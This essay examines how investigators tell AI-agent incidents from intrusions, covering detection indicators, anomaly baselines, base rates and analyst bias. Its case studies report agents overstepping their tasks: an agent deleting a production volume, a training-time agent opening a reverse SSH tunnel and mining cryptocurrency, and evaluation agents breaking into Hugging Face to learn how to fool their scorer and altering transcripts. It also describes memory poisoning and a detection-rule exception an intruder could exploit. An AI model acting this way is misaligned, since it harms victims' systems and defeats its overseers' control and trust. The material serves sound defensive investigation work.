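Ignoring such hits altogether would be a mistake, because an agent's activity can be risky even when no attacker is involved. Fishbein describes an agent that needed one token but copied every secret in a Mac's password store to a temporary file, exposing all of them for a while. Sophos argues that some rules should keep firing whoever caused the activity.

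Elastic examined July 2026 alerts from a Mac laptop and found that they could support either an innocent or a hostile explanation. Commands run under Claude Code opened a tunnel that made a program on the laptop reachable from the internet. Other commands logged in through a public tunnel address and retrieved spending figures. The session also installed startup entries to keep the tunnels running. Elastic's researchers thought a developer might have been managing a private dashboard remotely, or that something more serious might have happened. Reputation services had flagged the tunnel providers because attackers also use them, but the flags didn't show which explanation was right. The researchers recommended recording both.

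In the Huntress case, conventional indicators worked well against the actual intruders. A developer was using Codex to build two web applications on a Linux machine, and complained to it about loud fans. The cause was a hidden cryptocurrency miner. Codex quietened the fans by slowing the processor, but left the miner running. When the developer installed Huntress' security software, it raised alerts about at least two sets of attackers and also about Codex.

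One Codex command checked whether a local web application was responding, which an intruder might also do to find out what was running on the machine. To separate Codex's commands from the attackers', Huntress' analysts had to read Codex's session logs and chat history and compare the times. The attackers' server address couldn't explain what Codex had been doing, but it was useful for tracking the attackers. When someone reinfected the rebuilt machine on 16 April, the same address appeared again, and Huntress concluded that one of the earlier attackers had returned.

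### Agents leave indicators of their own

Investigators could respond by compiling indicators for agents. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, supports this idea. Unit 42 investigated a ransomware attack in which a criminal left much of the work to AI agents, which used more than 50 known attack techniques in under ten hours. It lists three signs of such an attack: structured Markdown, Python caches and paired asset folders.

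In this case, the agents passed information between sessions in Markdown files, which are plain text with simple formatting marks. Python caches are files that Python saves so that programs load faster. Unit 42 doesn't explain what it means by paired asset folders. A developer's machine may well contain Python caches even if no agent has run on it, and legitimate coding agents also keep notes in Markdown. For example, Claude Code had a Markdown memory file on the Mac that Elastic examined. The signs are probably more useful together, or on a server where nobody should be developing software.

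Some traces identify a particular product much more clearly. *FP* reports that Claude Code put the prefix "claude-pwd-ps-" on a temporary file whenever it ran a PowerShell command, and set the variable CLAUDECODE. The author's organisation then set Rapid7's software to ignore the rule for any command containing that prefix. This stopped the false alarms, but an intruder who knew about the exception could avoid the rule by adding the same text to a command. The author had considered also requiring the command to come from Claude Code's folder, but decided that the prefix was enough.

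Behaviour can also reveal an agent. Elastic summarises signs that responders noticed in the July attack on Hugging Face. The agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, and followed skilled moves with malformed commands. They also searched for terms connected with a benchmark, which hinted at their purpose. Elastic recommends using these signs as context for other evidence and not alerting on them alone.

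Hugging Face had plenty of indicators of compromise, and eventually reconstructed about 17,600 actions. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, already attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* quotes the company's description of software apparently built on a framework for security research. But eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that Hugging Face had not determined which model was behind the agents. OpenAI did not disclose until 21 July that the agents were its own and had been taking part in an internal evaluation.

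Knowing which product was used doesn't identify who used it either. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attacker who ran about a dozen agents through a commercial coding assistant inside a customer's network in May 2026. The agents wrote malware and tested it against security products. An investigator who found traces of the assistant there could easily have mistaken them for a developer's work.

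Investigators sometimes can't establish whether an agent took part. In two Sophos cases, a malicious software package ran on a customer's machine, and the company's analysts could not confirm whether a person or an agent had started the installation.

Agent traces can lead to a person when they are connected to an account. In another case, Sophos traced a remote-control program to a public GitHub project whose history showed how the program had developed over several days. The history also showed contributions from an account named "claude" and from a human account that Sophos associated with the attacker. The connection to the human account helped identify whose agent it was.

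Identifying the right person still doesn't show whether the agent was authorized to act. Claude Code's temporary file would look the same whether or not the user had asked for the deletion, as would the log entry for Dana's deleted storage volume.

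## Why do anomaly baselines mislead investigators?

An investigator using an anomaly baseline compares an account's activity with that account's own history rather than with traces from other victims, so nobody needs to have seen the attack before. This seems better suited to an agent that brings no malware, since a deletion nobody asked for ought to look unusual.

*An Intrusion-Detection Model* (Denning, 1987) bases anomaly detection on the assumption that security violations show up as abnormal patterns of use. Someone who has broken into an account may log in at different hours from its owner. An employee who leaks documents may send them to a printer they don't normally use. In both examples, someone uses the account for a new purpose, and the pattern of use changes as a result.

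Sommer and Paxson (2010) warned in *Outside the Closed World* that anomaly detectors find unusual activity, and someone must still work out whether it is harmful. They were writing about network traffic, which varies so much that harmless oddities are common. Agents produce harmless oddities too, but they can also do harm through activity that is entirely normal for the account.

### How a baseline works

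The software records an account's activity during a learning period, then checks later activity mainly for unusual volume and novelty. If a service account deletes an average of 20 records a day, with a standard deviation of 5, a volume test set to three standard deviations will flag any day with more than 35 deletions. A novelty test flags events such as the first time an account opens a particular database.

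Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested baselines of this kind in a simulated company with 200 employees, 23 software services and 26 types of attack. The baselines found 56% of the attacks but raised 317 false alarms a day. When limited to ten false alarms a day, they found 7%. Adding up weak signals about the same person or service found 63% within the same limit, once the detection rules had been tuned. Passing suspicion between linked identities raised that to 71%.

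A departure from a baseline is therefore more useful combined with other evidence than alone. The simulation contained no AI agents, and its logs were more complete than a real company's would be. On a real set of login records, Canale's methods found the simulated attackers only once within the limit.

### What goes wrong when the account belongs to an agent

An agent's tasks can change from one session to the next. Suppose an agent spends a month fixing software tests, and its user then asks it to move a database. It will open new tables and run new commands, which a baseline built from that month may flag even though they are innocent. A baseline wide enough to cover every task the agent might receive will accept almost anything.

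In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) measured how much a detector can depend on familiar tasks. The detector saw only which tools the agent called, the length of each result and a numerical code for each call's inputs. Its score was how often it ranked a session manipulated by an attacker as more suspicious than a normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. The detector scored 0.898 when the test sessions came from the same tasks as the training sessions, but only 0.640 when the tasks were new, because much of its apparent skill came from recognizing the task.

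A new model or prompt can also change an agent's behaviour overnight. An agent might fetch 300 customer records one at a time on Monday, then fetch them all with one query on Tuesday after an update. The job is the same, but a baseline could flag Tuesday's query as a mass export, and an investigator who doesn't know about the update may mistake it for the start of a theft. Relearning the baseline after every update would avoid the false alarm but leave the account with no useful history for a while.

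When a person and an agent share an account, the baseline mixes their activity and doesn't describe either one accurately. Suppose Dana uses her agent every other day, and her account makes 2,040 requests on those days and 40 on the days she works alone. The average is 1,040 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 1,000, so a detector set to three standard deviations above the average won't alert until the account exceeds 4,040. A thief with Dana's token could make 3,000 requests on a day when she works alone, 75 times her usual number, without triggering an alert.

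Separating the two wouldn't settle which standard to apply to the agent. In *The Insider Threat That Doesn’t Sleep*, a post from the monitoring-software company Splunk, Sharad warns that judging an agent by human standards may produce many false alarms, while treating it as ordinary automation may hide real anomalies.

The harmful action may also be a routine call on the wrong target. An agent that cleans up test environments might delete ten storage volumes a day. If the eleventh holds the production database, the only difference in the log may be the volume's identifier, and new identifiers are normal for test volumes. Zavrak's results suggest this is a serious weakness. A detector that could read the full content of tool calls caught 86.9% of the sessions in which an attacker had changed both the inputs and the results. It caught 36.8% when the attacker had changed only an input, such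 as a file path, though that figure is rough because it comes from only 57 sessions.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which covers finding agents that employees use without approval, compares an agent with an ordinary program that runs the same script and makes the same pattern of connections. Rules based on behaviour alone must flag both or neither. The paper concludes that whether a tool is authorised depends on identity and policy, not behaviour. This seems right, but the paper's setup also assumes that the user asked for whatever the agent does, which was not true of the PocketOS deletion.

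Finally, repeated overreach can become part of the baseline. If an agent has opened a file of keys every night for two months, opening it again tonight counts as normal. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, noted that an attacker could deliberately train a detector to accept bad behaviour this way. An agent could have the same effect without anyone intending it.

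Some useful features of detectors make this worse. Canale's best methods remove a lot of noise by giving less weight to rules that fire often. They divide a signal's score by 1 + f/10, where f is the number of times the rule fires in a day. If agents set off a rule about reading keys 90 times a day, a hit caused by a thief gets only a tenth of its original score.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions in a month, and 5 of those sessions do harm. A very good detector might catch 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flag only 0.5% of the others.

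| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Harmless sessions | 500 | 99,495 | 99,995 |

Of about 504.5 alarms, 4.5 are real, which is under 1%. Axelsson gives the general formula, which follows from Bayes' theorem. With these numbers it becomes:

```
P(harm | alarm) = P(harm) × P(alarm | harm)
                  ÷ [P(harm) × P(alarm | harm)
                     + P(no harm) × P(alarm | no harm)]

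                = 0.00005 × 0.9
                  ÷ [0.00005 × 0.9 + 0.99995 × 0.005]

                ≈ 0.009
```

An alarm here is strong evidence of harm because it multiplies the odds of harm by 180, but harm remains improbable because the odds before the alarm were about 1 to 20,000. Catching every harmful session would raise the share of real alarms to only 1%. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than one harmless session in about 22,000.

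Axelsson's example was a small computer installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector caught every intrusive record and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of the others, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Axelsson thought staff would soon ignore such a system, and cited research on power stations and paper mills in which operators lost faith in alarms when about half were false.

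Axelsson also conceded that his example might not suit anomaly detectors, because a stolen account may behave oddly across many records. The example of 100,000 sessions avoids this problem by counting sessions instead of records.

After an incident, investigators can mistake the same 500 false alarms for signs of an intrusion. Suppose someone has deleted the customer database, and 20 of the month's false alarms happen to concern it. One is for an agent's first use of a tool, at two in the morning, another for an unusually large query, and a third for reading an unfamiliar configuration file. All three would have occurred even if nobody had deleted anything, but in date order they look like an intruder exploring, collecting data and searching for keys.

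An investigator who selects only the alarms that fit can tell a story about an intruder in almost any busy database. Investigators can test this by running the same search on a similar database that nobody damaged. If it returns as many suspicious alarms, those from the deleted database are poor evidence of an intruder.

Investigators can also easily misread a missing alarm. In the example, an unflagged session picked at random is almost certainly harmless, because nearly all sessions are. But once the database is gone, the investigator knows that some session did harm, and the detector misses one harmful session in ten. The lack of an alarm is still evidence that the agent's session was harmless, but much weaker evidence than the detector's everyday record suggests. If the harm came from a routine call on the wrong target, the chance that the detector missed it may be far higher than one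 in ten.

### Experiments on agent traces

Several recent experiments tested whether software can find harmful runs in agents' recorded tool calls. The detectors differed widely, and most do not use a baseline for a single account.

Zavrak trained detectors on normal and attacked sessions. The main collection, RAS-Eval, contained 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions on tasks such as managing files and calendars. The other, ATBench, had about 500 of each, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks. One of the best detectors was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. It used the content of the agent's requests and the results.

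In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) trained a language model on security material, including synthetic agent traces, and tested it on 30 traces. When an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, the model labelled the sequence "data exfiltration". It labelled the ordinary process of testing and releasing software "privilege escalation". Del Rosario blames the training data. An estimated 90% of it concerned attacks, so the model had few examples of normal work and learned to treat any series of steps as a threat.

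*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) came closest to a true baseline. The system learns from an agent's normal runs which tools usually follow which, splits the runs into short sequences, and uses a language model to summarise when each sequence is appropriate. For an agent that directs patients to hospital departments, it might learn that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. It flags a new run if the sequence is unfamiliar, or familiar but wrong for the symptoms. Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested it on this agent and on one that files purchasing requests.

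| Experiment | Harmful or abnormal runs caught | Normal runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Zavrak, XGBoost on RAS-Eval | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Zavrak, XGBoost on ATBench | 64.3% | 27.4% |
| Del Rosario, 30 traces | 60% (9 of 15) | 67% (10 of 15) |
| Liu and colleagues, clinic agent | 96.3% | About 3% |
| Liu and colleagues, purchasing agent | 93.3% | About 7% |

The figures for Liu and colleagues are for the version that used DeepSeek-V3. Its false-alarm rates are calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy they report, which are consistent with a test on equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs. Del Rosario's detector labelled the remaining five normal traces "suspicious", so it classified none of the normal traces as harmless.

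Even the lowest of these false-alarm rates is several times the 0.5% in the invented example. At 3%, 100,000 sessions containing 5 harmful runs would produce about 3,000 false alarms. The detectors can still help after an incident, when an investigator may have only a few dozen sessions to examine and one of them very probably caused the damage.

Many of the harmful runs used tools the agent was supposed to have. The attacks in RAS-Eval mostly changed what went into or came out of a tool rather than which tools the agent called. Half of the abnormal runs in Liu and colleagues' work called tools in a familiar order but made a mistake, such as sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. Their system caught 148 of the 150 clinic runs of this kind.

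This is compatible with Zavrak's 36.8% for changed inputs because the clinic agent has one job and the symptoms largely determine the right department, so the run contains the evidence of a wrong target. But a coding agent's trace might contain nothing to show that a volume identifier belongs to production, and then no amount of training on past runs will reveal it.

The tests also omit much of what an investigator of a case like PocketOS would need to know. Most of the abnormal runs that Zavrak and Liu and colleagues used began with tampering, either a falsified result or an altered request. *TrajAD* (2026) made its abnormal runs by altering normal ones, and found that general-purpose language models struggled to tell them apart. Neither method reproduces an agent that receives an ordinary task and oversteps it unprompted, so detection rates for that case could be higher or lower.

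### Harm spread over several sessions

Some agents keep a memory between sessions, so an action may result from something that happened weeks earlier. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and classifies threats partly by how long they take to develop. In one example, an agent finds a hostile document during a routine web search, and the document corrupts its memory. Weeks later, the corrupted memory changes what the agent does in an unrelated session, with no detectable anomaly on either occasion.

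A baseline that treats each session separately cannot connect the session in which an agent saves a note to memory with a later session that reads it. To connect them, it would have to cover what the agent wrote, which document the note came from, and which later sessions read it, over a period long enough to include both events. Even then, saving a note after a web search is normal, and so is reading it later. An investigator would need the content of the note to see that anything was wrong.

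A baseline that scores actions one at a time will also miss harm from a combination of permitted actions, such as reading a private file and then emailing it, although software can look for known combinations. It's hard to say how well any method handles harm that builds up across sessions, because none of the benchmarks Chu surveyed tests for it. No second person checked Chu's classifications of the papers, so the survey is a better guide to the kinds of threat than to their exact numbers.

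### When a baseline is useful

Sharad argues that behavioural analytics carries over to agents because an agent, much like an employee, has credentials and makes its own decisions. Security teams already know how to model employees, and they can likewise record an agent's tool calls, learn its usual pattern and look for departures from its role. In this view, the main obstacle is missing records, not methods. Splunk sells software for this, and Sharad's post promotes conference sessions that end with the software catching a simulated attack. Even so, the results from the clinic and purchasing agents give the argument some support.

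An agent with its own account and a narrow job may even be more regular than a person. It doesn't travel, change departments or work late before a deadline. The clinic agent made fewer than five tool calls in an average normal run, from a small set of tools, and an unexpected step was easy to find. A baseline is likely to work well if:

- the agent has its own account, and no person or other program uses it;
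- its job is narrow enough that the right tools and targets follow from the request;
- the log includes the inputs and results of tool calls, not just their names and times;
- the company records every change of model, prompt and tools, and relearns the baseline afterwards;
- somebody has checked that the history used for learning doesn't already contain overreach.

General-purpose coding agents on developers' machines do not meet most of these conditions. A baseline for a single credential may still work when one for the whole account would not. If Railway had kept a separate history for each token, and PocketOS had used its token only for web domains, as intended, "volumeDelete" would have been the first request of its kind and an obvious anomaly. An investigator could have learned from the alarm that the token had been put to a new use, but not whether an agent or a thief had used it.

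## How does the search for an attacker lead an investigation astray?

When either a credential thief or an AI agent could have triggered an alarm, investigators often test for theft first, because they learn their models and vocabulary from cases that involved an attacker.

### An adversary by definition

*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) describes a method for recording and connecting the events of an intrusion. Each event has four corners: the adversary who acts, the capability (a tool or technique), the infrastructure that carries it (such as a server or an email address), and the victim. An analyst fills in the known corners and uses them to find the others. For example, malware on a victim's machine may lead to the server it contacts, and the server's address may lead to more victims.

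The method rests on a set of axioms. The first is that every intrusion event involves "an adversary taking a step towards an intended goal". The second is that adversaries, including insiders, seek to compromise computers to satisfy their needs. The sixth is that adversary and victim always have a relationship, however distant, because the victim has something the adversary wants, such as money, secrets, computing power or publicity.

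Caltagirone and colleagues expect the adversary corner to be empty when an analyst first records an event. They treat an empty corner as a gap in knowledge and a reason to keep looking. This is good advice when there is an adversary to find. For the PocketOS deletion, an analyst could enter curl as the capability, a PocketOS machine and Railway's API as the infrastructure, and PocketOS as the victim. The adversary corner would stay blank, and the analyst would have no standard way to record that there may have been no attacker.

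Each entry also has a confidence value, which Caltagirone and colleagues deliberately leave undefined. An analyst could use it to record doubt about whether an adversary existed, but would more naturally use it to record doubt about who the adversary was.

The fourth axiom requires malicious activity to have two or more phases, because an adversary must at least choose a victim before acting. Analysts can't use this to test for malice, since most ordinary work also has a preparatory step. An analyst who already believed in an attacker could record the PocketOS agent's search for a token as reconnaissance and the deletion as the objective, and the case would fit the model.

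Caltagirone and colleagues use "intrusion" for all malicious activity against computers, so the first axiom is close to true by definition. The problem arises when an organisation applies the model before establishing that anything malicious happened. If it opens an intrusion case on the first morning, it treats the activity as malicious before investigating whether it was.

### Words that bring in a motive

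Much of the vocabulary of intrusion analysis describes an event and a motive together. The table separates them for five common terms.

| Term | What a record may show | What the term adds |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | A program listed files or checked which services were running | Somebody was choosing a target |
| Persistence | A program starts by itself after a restart | Somebody wanted to keep their access |
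| Lateral movement | An account used on one machine logged in to another | Somebody was working towards a target |
| Command and control | A machine fetched instructions from an outside server | An adversary was directing it |
| Exfiltration | Data left the company's network | Somebody was stealing it |

Some formal definitions of intrusion terms include the adversary's motive. Caltagirone and colleagues define command and control as communication intended to move the adversary towards its goals, and give exfiltrating data as one example. They use "persistence" to mean an adversary's continued efforts to get access or information from the same victim. The security software that blocked Cursor's startup script as "persistence" had detected only a file in a startup folder.

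Suppose the first analyst on the case of the emailed quarterly report writes that an agent "exfiltrated financial data to several hundred external recipients". A colleague who reads this may start by investigating the recipients. If the analyst instead describes the same emails by writing that an agent "emailed the quarterly report to every customer in the address book", the colleague is more likely to ask what the manager told the agent to do.

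Loaded terms such as "exfiltration" are useful shorthand once there is evidence of an attacker. Until then, an analyst can write "data left the network", which is only a few words longer, and change it to "exfiltration" later. Changing "exfiltration" back is harder, because other people may already have acted on the word.

### How background information affects examiners

Sunde and Dror (2021), in *A Hierarchy of Expert Performance (HEP) Applied to Digital Forensics*, tested whether information about a case changes what digital examiners find. They gave 53 examiners from eight countries the same copy of a suspect's hard drive. Some received only basic information. Others also learned that the suspect had confessed, that she had a strong motive, or that the police thought someone had framed her.

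The examiners who thought the suspect might have been framed recorded the fewest traces, and those who knew of a motive recorded the most. Examiners with the same background information also often disagreed, so that information was not the only source of variation.

The groups differed in the traces they recorded, before anyone had to interpret those traces. This matters for an agent incident because a second investigator often works from the first one's report. If the first investigator has heard "we've been hacked" and leaves out the entries that point to an agent, a second investigator who reads only the report can't tell that they are missing.

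The experiment had only 53 participants, about 13 in each of four conditions, and they all examined the same hard drive. The background information concerned a person's guilt, whereas an investigator of an agent incident may not know whether any person meant harm. It's reasonable to expect a similar effect when the background information is "someone broke in", but the experiment didn't test that.

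### The ROME alerts

A team at Alibaba first misdiagnosed an agent incident, then corrected the diagnosis. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the incident, which happened while the team was training ROME, an openly available model for agents, with reinforcement learning. ROME attempted tasks inside sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), and software scored the results and adjusted the model to make successful behaviour more likely.

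Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, and the team held an urgent meeting. The alerts were severe and varied, including some for attempts to reach resources on the internal network and others for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The team first treated this as a "conventional security incident" and considered whether someone had misconfigured the controls on outgoing traffic or an outsider had compromised the servers. Neither explanation involved the model. A misconfiguration could explain how the traffic got out but not what sent it, and the obvious candidate was an intruder.

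The violations then recurred over several training runs, with no clear pattern in time. The team compared the firewall alert times with its system records and training traces. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code. In the model's logs for those episodes, the team found the agent starting the tool calls that led to the traffic.

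In the most striking case, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection made from inside a network that lets an outside computer in. It had also used the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. The team says neither was requested in the task prompts or needed for the tasks.

The team changed its diagnosis after seeing that the alerts coincided with the agent's tool use. The alerts' recurrence had prompted the team to look for a match, but recurrence alone was also consistent with an intruder who came and went.

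A match in time between alerts and an agent's activity can be very strong evidence that the agent caused them or almost worthless, depending on how many servers the agent is using. Suppose the agent is running code on 20% of the training servers at any moment, and an unconnected intruder sets off alerts on servers at random. The probability that five alerts all come from servers where the agent is running code is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If the agent is running code on 95% of the servers, the probability is 0.95⁵, or 77%, so the match is very weak evidence.

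The system that managed ROME's sandboxes can run tens of thousands of them at once, so an investigator would need to match each alert to a particular sandbox as well as to a time. *Let It Flow* refers to "specific episodes", which suggests that the team did this, but the account of the incident doesn't describe the matching or give the number of other episodes that were running.

Even a perfect match between the timing of the mining traffic and the agent's tool use leaves other explanations open. If the agent had installed a software package containing a hidden miner, the traffic would also have started during tool use. The team saw in the logs that the agent itself started the actions, which makes that less likely. But a hostile instruction in a file the agent read could have produced the same logs. The team rules out the task prompts, but doesn't say whether it checked the other material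 the agent had read.

The developers also wrote the account themselves. It gives no dates, alert counts or log extracts, so outsiders can't check the diagnosis. The finding embarrassed the team, which is some reason to believe it, but the team also used the incident to introduce its new safety training data.

If the account is right, the firewall correctly flagged computers that were probing the internal network and sending mining traffic. The team then explained that activity incorrectly, and better detection would not have prevented the mistake.

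The evidence also closely resembled an intrusion. Intruders often open a tunnel to an outside address as a foothold, probe the network to explore it, and mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers for profit. In the Huntress case, the hidden miner did belong to an intruder. The ROME team could have changed every password and rebuilt every server without removing the cause, because the model would have gone back into training on the clean machines.

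### An intrusion without an outside attacker

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a real intrusion, in which agents used exploits and exposed credentials. Looking for entry, spread and theft was the right approach, and it worked well. In its 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face could already report that the intrusion had begun with a malicious dataset and that the actor had then gained wider privileges, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

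Hugging Face's later timeline is more detailed. The company sorted the roughly 17,600 recovered actions into about 6,280 groups, running from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, according to its account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). It had recovered the actions from logs on a code sandbox that the agent had used. This record was unusually good for a victim because it included activity outside the company's own servers.

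Hugging Face used its own AI agents to analyse the log, and says they did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the investigators' requests as if they came from attackers, because the material contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines.

The SANS Internet Storm Center considers the operator's speed and autonomy new but its moves familiar. That familiarity probably explains why conventional methods reconstructed the path so well. They were much less useful for finding out who was running the agents and why.

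### Who knew what, and when

In its disclosure, Hugging Face said the unidentified model behind the attack might have been a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards, or an openly available model without restrictions. Both possibilities suggest that a person had chosen a model to attack with. But most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI was testing, with some safeguards switched off, to see how well it could hack.

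Hugging Face may have considered a wider range of suspects than its disclosure suggests. The following week its chief executive, Delangue, posted that the company had suspected a frontier laboratory, a developer of the most advanced models, because the attack was so sophisticated. He wrote this with hindsight, and the disclosure doesn't mention this suspicion, so it's hard to know how seriously the company had pursued it.

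The table tracks what the two companies knew, mostly according to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. ExploitGym is the test of hacking ability the agents were taking.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | Traces an alert about network scanning to an ExploitGym run, which on-call staff say need not stop |
| 5 July | | Finds that someone or something has taken control of an internal package server, and takes it offline |
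| 16 July | Discloses the intrusion, with the model unknown, and says it has told law enforcement | |
| 17 July | | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | | Traces a new alert to an ExploitGym run, but sees no connection with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Confirms that it has already replaced two credentials that OpenAI found | Finds Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside account that the agents had used |
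| 21 July | | Announces that its models were involved |

OpenAI had found the credentials while investigating its own alert, and Hugging Face recognised two of them from its own investigation, which connected the two investigations. Hugging Face also reported finding the same outside account and the hostname of an OpenAI server.

Hugging Face therefore had a clue to the operator in its evidence, though OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found the hostname or whether anyone there recognised it. An intrusion analyst might still have misinterpreted it. Caltagirone and colleagues warn that attackers often work through other people's machines, and that the victim of one event may become infrastructure for the next. By that reasoning, an OpenAI server in the evidence could have meant that the attacker had broken into OpenAI first.

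OpenAI also first saw itself as a possible victim. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. It already had records of its agents attacking an internal server, but had not yet connected them with the news from Hugging Face.

The June alert shows a different mistake. OpenAI's responders correctly traced it to one of the company's own evaluations, and the run continued. The technical report doesn't give the on-call staff's reasons, but people who usually worry about outsiders can easily conclude that an internal test is harmless. Finding that no outsider was involved should have led them to ask whether the agents were staying within their task. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them during this period.

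The delay in identifying the operator allowed the evaluations to continue. Hugging Face shut the agents out of its own systems on 13 July, but only OpenAI could stop the evaluations. OpenAI did so after the alert of 19 July, but agents had already gained control of more of OpenAI's own infrastructure that day.

Hugging Face had reported an unknown attacker to law enforcement. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear on 21 July whether the company would withdraw the complaint. Delangue said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

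### Why the agents did it

Identifying who ran the agents did not establish what the agents were trying to do. In the timeline that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face inferred that they were trying to steal the solutions to the test, which was a reasonable inference from their actions. OpenAI confirms that agents downloaded private benchmark files, and says they were looking for models, datasets and solutions connected with their tasks.

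METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached a different conclusion. METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. About 1,200 agents took part in these exchanges, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

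An unintended fault in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible. These agents had already worked out how to produce the required answers, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check their methods and disqualify them for cheating. METR concluded that they seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on the check on methods.

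An investigator could not have learned from Hugging Face's servers whether the agents wanted solutions or wanted to understand the scorer. In either case, the agents would have looked for material about ExploitGym and downloaded it. Those downloads are about equally likely under both explanations, so recovering more of them would not have helped the investigator choose between the two.

The transcripts also contain evidence about whether the agents thought their tasks authorised the attack. METR found that agents recognised it as unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Fortune (2026), by contrast, suggested in July that the models might not have considered their actions cheating, and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira's remark may still be right, since an agent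 can know it is overstepping without wanting to do damage.

Investigators also need to know whom the agents meant to deceive before they can call an action deceptive. Hugging Face's first disclosure described separating real impact from "decoy activity", which implies an attempt to mislead the defenders. The agents were interested in deception, but whenever METR saw them reasoning about altering their transcripts, the aim was to fool the scorer, never a human. Some of the supposed decoys may have been failed experiments or several agents trying the same thing, though neither organisation examined that possibility.

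METR's conclusion is the best available account of the purpose, but it is less certain than Hugging Face's reconstruction of the path. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents that they call often unreliable. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published report, though METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. The agents under investigation had also altered some of the transcripts, although METR saw only small-scale tests of this. Finally, an agent's written reasoning is evidence of why it acted but doesn't prove it.

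The difference between the two purposes hardly affects what Hugging Face had to repair, but it matters more to OpenAI. If the agents had wanted solutions, hiding the solutions better might have removed the temptation. If they wanted to get past the scorer because their tasks were impossible, OpenAI would also need to find and remove those tasks, and a list of 17,600 attacker actions would not have led anyone to look for them.

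## How similar is an agent incident to an attacker living off the land?

Some intruders leave as little malware behind as the PocketOS agent did. They live off the land, using tools and accounts already present in the victim's systems. Investigators have methods for these cases and may be tempted to use them for agent incidents, which can look similar.

### Tracing an intruder who brings no malware

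The main guidance is *Identifying and Mitigating Living Off the Land Techniques*, which CISA wrote with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from four other countries, including the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024). It draws on real intrusions and on exercises in which CISA's testers attacked networks using built-in tools. Defenders rarely noticed the testers. Administrators use the same tools every day, security products often trust them, and there are generally few conventional indicators of compromise to search for.

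Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, works this way. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory from CISA, describes its break-ins at communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The group usually gets in by exploiting a flaw in a router, firewall or similar device. It then collects administrators' credentials and logs in with them. At one water organisation, it spent nine months moving to a file server, two management servers and a domain controller, the machine that checks logins on a Windows network. One of the management servers held saved connections that may have led to water treatment plants and an electrical substation.

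Investigators could still reconstruct a good deal. In one intrusion, a firewall's crash logs contained evidence of the exploit. On a domain controller, the command history showed that someone had exported a list of successful logins, and the disk's file table revealed another file that someone had created and deleted.

The joint guide uses a single command to show what investigators should collect. Ntdsutil is a Windows program for maintaining the database of a network's user accounts. It can take a snapshot of the database, from which an intruder can copy every user's hashed password. Because an administrator might have a good reason to run the same command, the guide recommends combining several records:

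- the full text of the command;
- the files it created, and any attempts to open the account database;
- the use of special privileges;
- remote connections and data transfers at about the same time;
- login records, which help to show who ran the command and whether that account normally does such work.

The command also works in a shortened form, so a search for its exact text can miss it.

MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2017) is the entry on the use of working credentials in ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. MITRE updated the entry in May 2026, and its examples now include an attack on Mexican government systems in which the attacker had Claude Code log in with stolen credentials. The entry defines the technique as something adversaries do, so the label implies an attacker, as "exfiltration" does.

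### How common these intrusions are

According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), 82% of the security company's detections in 2025 involved no malware, up from 51% in 2020. The company counted detections, not intrusions, and one intruder may set off several.

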